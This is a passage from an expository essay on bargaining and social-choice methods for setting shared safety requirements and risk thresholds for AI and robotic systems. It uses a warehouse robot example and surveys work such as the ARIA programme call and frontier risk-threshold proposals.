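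The minimum a party will accept in bargaining can be compared to a participation constraint in economics, which requires that each party do at least as well as it could outside the agreement. By that standard, a board that ranks by p has a reservation level of 0.90 when the robot would otherwise stay in the aisle. The board may announce that it will accept only p = 1, but refusing an offer above 0.90 would lower p. If failed talks lead to shutdown, the board's refusal is sincere, because shutdown has a higher p than anything it refuses. A designer can therefore protect the requirement without imposing a limit by making the fallback safer.

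An announced minimum must also not replace the true disagreement point, because the board would then gain just by announcing one. Suppose the board announces a minimum of 0.95. If an arbitrator treats it as a limit, Nash's solution stays at p = 0.96. If the arbitrator measures the board's gains from 0.95 instead of 0.90, the solution moves to p = 0.985 and the operator's throughput falls from 6 to 3.5.

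### Bargaining in tiers

The parties could first bargain over the probabilities of their specifications and then, among the policies that achieve the agreed probabilities, over everything else.

Suppose the operator's specification is "every order eventually ships", and two policies satisfy both this and the board's specification with probability one. The quiet one has a secondary utility of 4 for the board and 2 for the operator, and the busy one has 2 and 6. The first tier selects a probability of one for both specifications, since nothing is better for either party. If both secondary utilities are zero without an agreement, the product of the gains in the second tier is

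(2 + 2λ)(6 − 4λ),

where λ is the chance of the quiet policy. The product is highest at λ = 1/4, where the board gains 2.5 and the operator gains 5. A third policy worth 100 to each party would lose to this lottery if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of violating either specification.

The set of policies that satisfy the specifications with given probabilities is convex, so Nash's theorem can apply in both tiers. But if the specifications can't both be satisfied with probability one, the first tier produces a compromise, such as probabilities of 0.83 and 0.74. Often only one policy or lottery achieves exactly that pair, so there is nothing left to bargain over in the second tier. The lexicographic rule for a single decision-maker is limited in the same way, because exact ties are rare.

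The outcome also depends heavily on which goals count as specifications. In the original warehouse example, the operator cares only about throughput, so the first tier includes only the board's goal and the board gets p = 1. This gives the operator a reason to restate its goal as a specification, such as "move at least six parcels in the first hour".

### A threshold or an exchange rate

A threshold slightly below one keeps the advantages of a limit and, like the bounds on harm described earlier, tolerates small changes in the model. With a limit of p ≥ 0.999, Nash's solution for a board that ranks by p is a lottery with a 1.25% chance of the fast policy, which has a throughput of 2.1.

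When the limit is between 0.96 and 1, the solution in this example has p exactly at the limit, so the parties take all the risk they are allowed. At a limit of 0.98, the throughput is 4. With a positive allowance, free information can again make people worse off, as under Telser's cap.

A finite exchange rate can enter the procedure in two ways, with very different results. Inside the board's own utility, it has a limited effect when the fallback is the parked robot. But suppose an arbitrator gives up on bargaining and chooses the policy with the highest value of

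throughput + wp.

The slow policy scores 2 + w and the fast one scores 10 + 0.92w, so the slow policy wins whenever w is above 100. A joint rate of 101 parcels an hour per unit of p is therefore enough to select the slow policy, which even an infinite private weight can't do. This is because rescaling a term can change which policy has the highest sum, but rescaling a factor doesn't change which has the highest Nash product. The joint rate still gives no general guarantee, because a large enough gain can justify some risk under any fixed penalty.

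### When two requirements conflict

Suppose two laboratories share one robot. The first requires the robot to spend tonight in its bay, and so does the second. Either requirement can have probability one, but no run satisfies both, so their probabilities p and q satisfy

p + q ≤ 1.

If both requirements are limits, no policy remains. The pass-or-fail rule doesn't help either, because no agreement gives both laboratories anything they value.

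If each laboratory ranks policies by its probability of getting the robot, and failed talks leave both with zero, the Nash solution maximises pq, the product of these probabilities, and gives each laboratory a probability of one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same probabilities. The laboratories can carry out this agreement with a coin toss. Neither requirement is met before the toss, but afterwards one laboratory is certain to have the robot and the other is certain not to.

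The winner's p is now 1, but this doesn't show that the procedure met the winner's requirement, since the same procedure could have left the winner with nothing. The requirement has to apply either before or after the toss, and a party that can decide which once it knows the result will choose whichever suits it. The agreement also depends on the loser keeping to it, but after the toss the loser gains nothing from cooperating and has good reason to ask for a new negotiation.

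Choo and colleagues give a similar example with two options, where one stakeholder needs the first to have a probability of at least 0.6 and the other needs the same for the second, so no lottery satisfies both. When two specifications exclude each other, their thresholds are compatible only if they add up to at most one, so lowering both from 1 to 0.99 leaves the conflict in place. A second robot, or a requirement to have the robot every other night, would remove it.

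A designer can detect such conflicts before anyone bargains. If p and q both equal 1, a policy that meets both requirements violates each specification with probability zero, so it also has probability zero of violating at least one of them. A policy therefore meets both requirements exactly when it satisfies the combined specification "φ and ψ" with probability one, and the usual checking algorithm can determine whether such a policy exists. With thresholds of 0.99, the same argument guarantees only a 0.98 chance that both specifications hold, because the two 0.01 chances of violation can add up.

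### Claiming that a preference is hard

A procedure that gives hard requirements special treatment rewards parties for claiming to have them. Suppose an arbitrator turns every such claim into a limit. If the board claims that it needs p = 1 and the operator claims that it needs 10 parcels an hour, no policy meets both limits and the robot stays in the aisle.

| | Operator makes no claim | Operator claims to need 10 |
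|---|---|---|
| Board makes no claim | p = 0.96, throughput 6 | p = 0.92, throughput 10 |
| Board claims to need p = 1 | p = 1, throughput 2 | p = 0.90, throughput 0 |

Each party does best by making the claim if the other doesn't, and by staying silent if the other does. This is a game of chicken. If neither knows what the other will do, then in one equilibrium each makes the claim with probability 2/3. The talks then fail 4/9 of the time, p averages 0.933 and throughput averages 3.3, so both parties do worse than if the arbitrator had ignored all claims.

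A board whose weight is already large gains little by exaggerating it when the fallback is the parked robot. When the fallback is shutdown, however, a board with a modest weight can secure p = 1 by exaggerating it, so a safe fallback that protects sincere requirements also rewards false ones.

If several stakeholders have to choose one risk limit, they can take the median of their proposals. If five stakeholders propose 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and zero, the median is 1 in 100,000. The stakeholder who wants 1 in a million can't lower it by claiming to need zero. More generally, if stakeholders like a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, nobody gains by misstating their favourite. But a stakeholder who sincerely needs a risk of zero is outvoted.

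### Risk aversion can be a weakness or a strength

Insisting on safety can weaken a party's bargaining position. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler showed in 1981 that when parties bargain over riskless outcomes, Nash's solution gives a party less if it becomes more averse to risk. The only risk in that case is that the talks fail, and a risk-averse party will concede more to avoid it.

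For example, two people who value money at face value split $100 equally. If one of them instead has the utility √x for x dollars, the product of their utilities is √x(100 − x), which is highest at x = 33.3, so the more cautious person gets a third of the money. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) notes that expected utility can represent this caution, because a person's attitude to risk is part of the shape of their utility function.

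Roth and Uriel Rothblum found in 1982 that risk aversion can help when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. Suppose two firms can run a project that gives the first firm a utility of 1 and the second 0.2, or one that bankrupts the first firm and gives the second 1. Disagreement gives both firms zero, and bankruptcy gives the first firm −k. If β is the chance of the project that causes bankruptcy, the product of their gains is

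(1 − (1 + k)β)(0.2 + 0.8β).

The best β is 12.5% at k = 1, about 4.2% at k = 2, and zero once k reaches 3. A larger k means more risk aversion when the utilities of disagreement and the safe project are held fixed. The first firm therefore gets a safer agreement by being more risk-averse.

These theorems concern expected utilities, so they don't directly cover strict priority, but a very large k approximates it. The result agrees with the warehouse example. A party averse to catastrophe has a strong bargaining position if it can avoid the catastrophe by refusing a deal, but a much weaker one if refusing leaves it exposed.

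### Combining preferences without bargaining

An arbitrator can also combine the parties' preferences into one ranking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what form this ranking must take if everyone has ordinary expected utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers have used his theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The argument assumes that the system and all the people satisfy the four axioms, and that the system prefers one lottery to another whenever all the people do. Fishburn published an analysis of the theorem in 1984.

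McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, extend the theorem to people with strict priorities. They assume independence, but neither continuity nor completeness. In one of their examples, a person finds fame and love infinitely more valuable than money. The person can't say whether one unit of fame is better than one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. Representing these preferences again requires vectors of utilities.

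The theorem's central condition is that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Roughly, this condition holds if and only if a linear transformation of the individuals' utility vectors represents society's ranking. If stronger conditions of the same kind also hold and the population is finite, society's ranking is represented by a sum of representations of the individuals' rankings.

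The theorem doesn't determine whose priorities come first. Suppose the board's vector is (p, v), where v is now a measure of quiet, and the operator's utility is its throughput, T. All three of these vectors, compared lexicographically, are sums of the required kind:

- (p, v + T) puts safety first and selects the slow policy.
- (wp + T, v) trades safety against throughput and selects the slow policy only if w is at least 100, with quiet deciding at exactly 100.
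- (T, p, v) puts throughput first and selects the fast policy.

Each ranking places one policy above another if it is better for one party and no worse for the other. Somebody still has to choose among the rankings, and that choice settles the dispute.

Unlike bargaining, this kind of aggregation ranks all lotteries without referring to what happens if the talks fail, and it requires somebody to decide how one party's utility compares with the other's. It also never ranks a lottery strictly above all the policies in it, because the lottery's vector is an average of theirs. Nash's solution, by contrast, ranks the even lottery above both the slow policy and the fast one. For the two laboratories, a sum that weights both requirements equally gives the same score to tossing a coin for the robot as to giving it to one of them.

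*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing utilities between people. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and measures how highly someone ranks a policy by the volume of a set of policies in this space. A requirement of p = 1 fits awkwardly into this method because, unless every policy complies, the compliant policies form a face or an edge of the space, which has no volume.

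### ARIA's call and the work that followed

In October 2024, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple directed invited proposals on how groups with different goals could agree on specifications and acceptable risks for AI systems. ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Its list of open problems included finding "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerance and preferences.

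The call suggests combining "reach-avoid" specifications, which require a system to reach a goal while avoiding certain states, into a function that scores each run. If the score is a single real number and the system maximises its expected value, the result satisfies continuity, so this approach amounts to a finite exchange rate. The call also suggests learning which combinations of the parties' goals are attainable and then applying a bargaining solution.

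Another suggestion is to ask the public for societal risk curves, which show how often people would tolerate accidents of different sizes. Such a curve might allow accidents that kill ten or more people once in a thousand years, but accidents that kill a thousand or more only once in a million years. Mixing two policies averages the frequency of each kind of accident, so such a limit also keeps the bargaining set convex.

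Dalrymple's programme later funded six teams. One, led by Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences with methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as voting. The team includes Paul Goldberg, who co-wrote with Choo and Teh the paper on unanimously acceptable lotteries.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 result of the project on "collective consent", addresses which options a society should permit and leaves the final choice among them to a later stage. The affected people set this limit together before bargaining. Each voter reports a utility for every option and the minimum utility they require to approve it.

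The disapproval veto core is a rule that lets a minority block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group of s voters out of n can block an option if none of them approves it and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. Suppose a safety board is one of five voters and there are 100 policies, half of which comply (p = 1). To block a policy, the board must prefer more than 80 others to it. If the board ranks policies by p and the non-compliant ones all have different values of p, it can block the worst 19. If it follows the stricter pass-or-fail rule, it prefers only the 50 compliant policies to any non-compliant one, so it can't block anything.

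Another of their rules protects the board better. If any options have everyone's approval, this rule permits only those. Otherwise, an option needs approval from at least half of the voters, and a minority of s out of n voters can block a share s/(n − s) of the options, so one voter in five can block a quarter of them.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One has 319 cases in which people judged four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 175 of them, at least one answer had everyone's approval. In 52 of the 319 cases, the disapproval veto core permitted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved.

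The study assumes that voters tell the truth, so it doesn't address voters who falsely claim that a requirement is hard. The set of options that the veto core permits can also be non-convex, and Nash's theorem wouldn't apply to bargaining over such a set. Both this paper and the one by Choo and colleagues determine which options are acceptable, but neither offers a bargaining solution for choosing among them.

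### Risk thresholds for AI

Recent proposals for limiting risks from advanced AI generally use thresholds that allow some risk. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the level at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting such thresholds with a margin of safety, because estimates for rare catastrophes are very uncertain. For example, if the highest acceptable risk is one in 10,000 and an estimate could be ten times too low, the estimated risk should be at most one in 100,000.

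Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum standards for all companies. They measure the risk of AI-assisted attacks by expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year times the probability that each succeeds times the average harm of a success. On this measure, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion attack counts the same as a certain extra loss of $10 million. A limit on expected harm therefore lets probability and severity offset each other, which a hard requirement never allows. They find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

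Some engineering rules place a strict requirement on a narrower condition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of a safety goal that no single failure may cause loss of life. This goal rules out every death caused by one failure but permits deaths that require two. If two independent parts each fail with probability 0.001 in a year, both fail in that year with probability one in a million. A designer can often meet the single-failure goal even when they cannot ensure with probability 1 that nobody dies.

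Companies mostly choose their own thresholds. The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare differ in kind. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional expected harm, OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for how it decides what risk to tolerate, after finding no evidence that the developer asked the public or sought guidance from regulators. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the lack of a socially accepted level of risk has allowed arms-race logic to weaken safety thresholds. A company that sets its own limit can relax it when a competitor relaxes its own, so the limit protects other people only if someone else has the power to enforce it.
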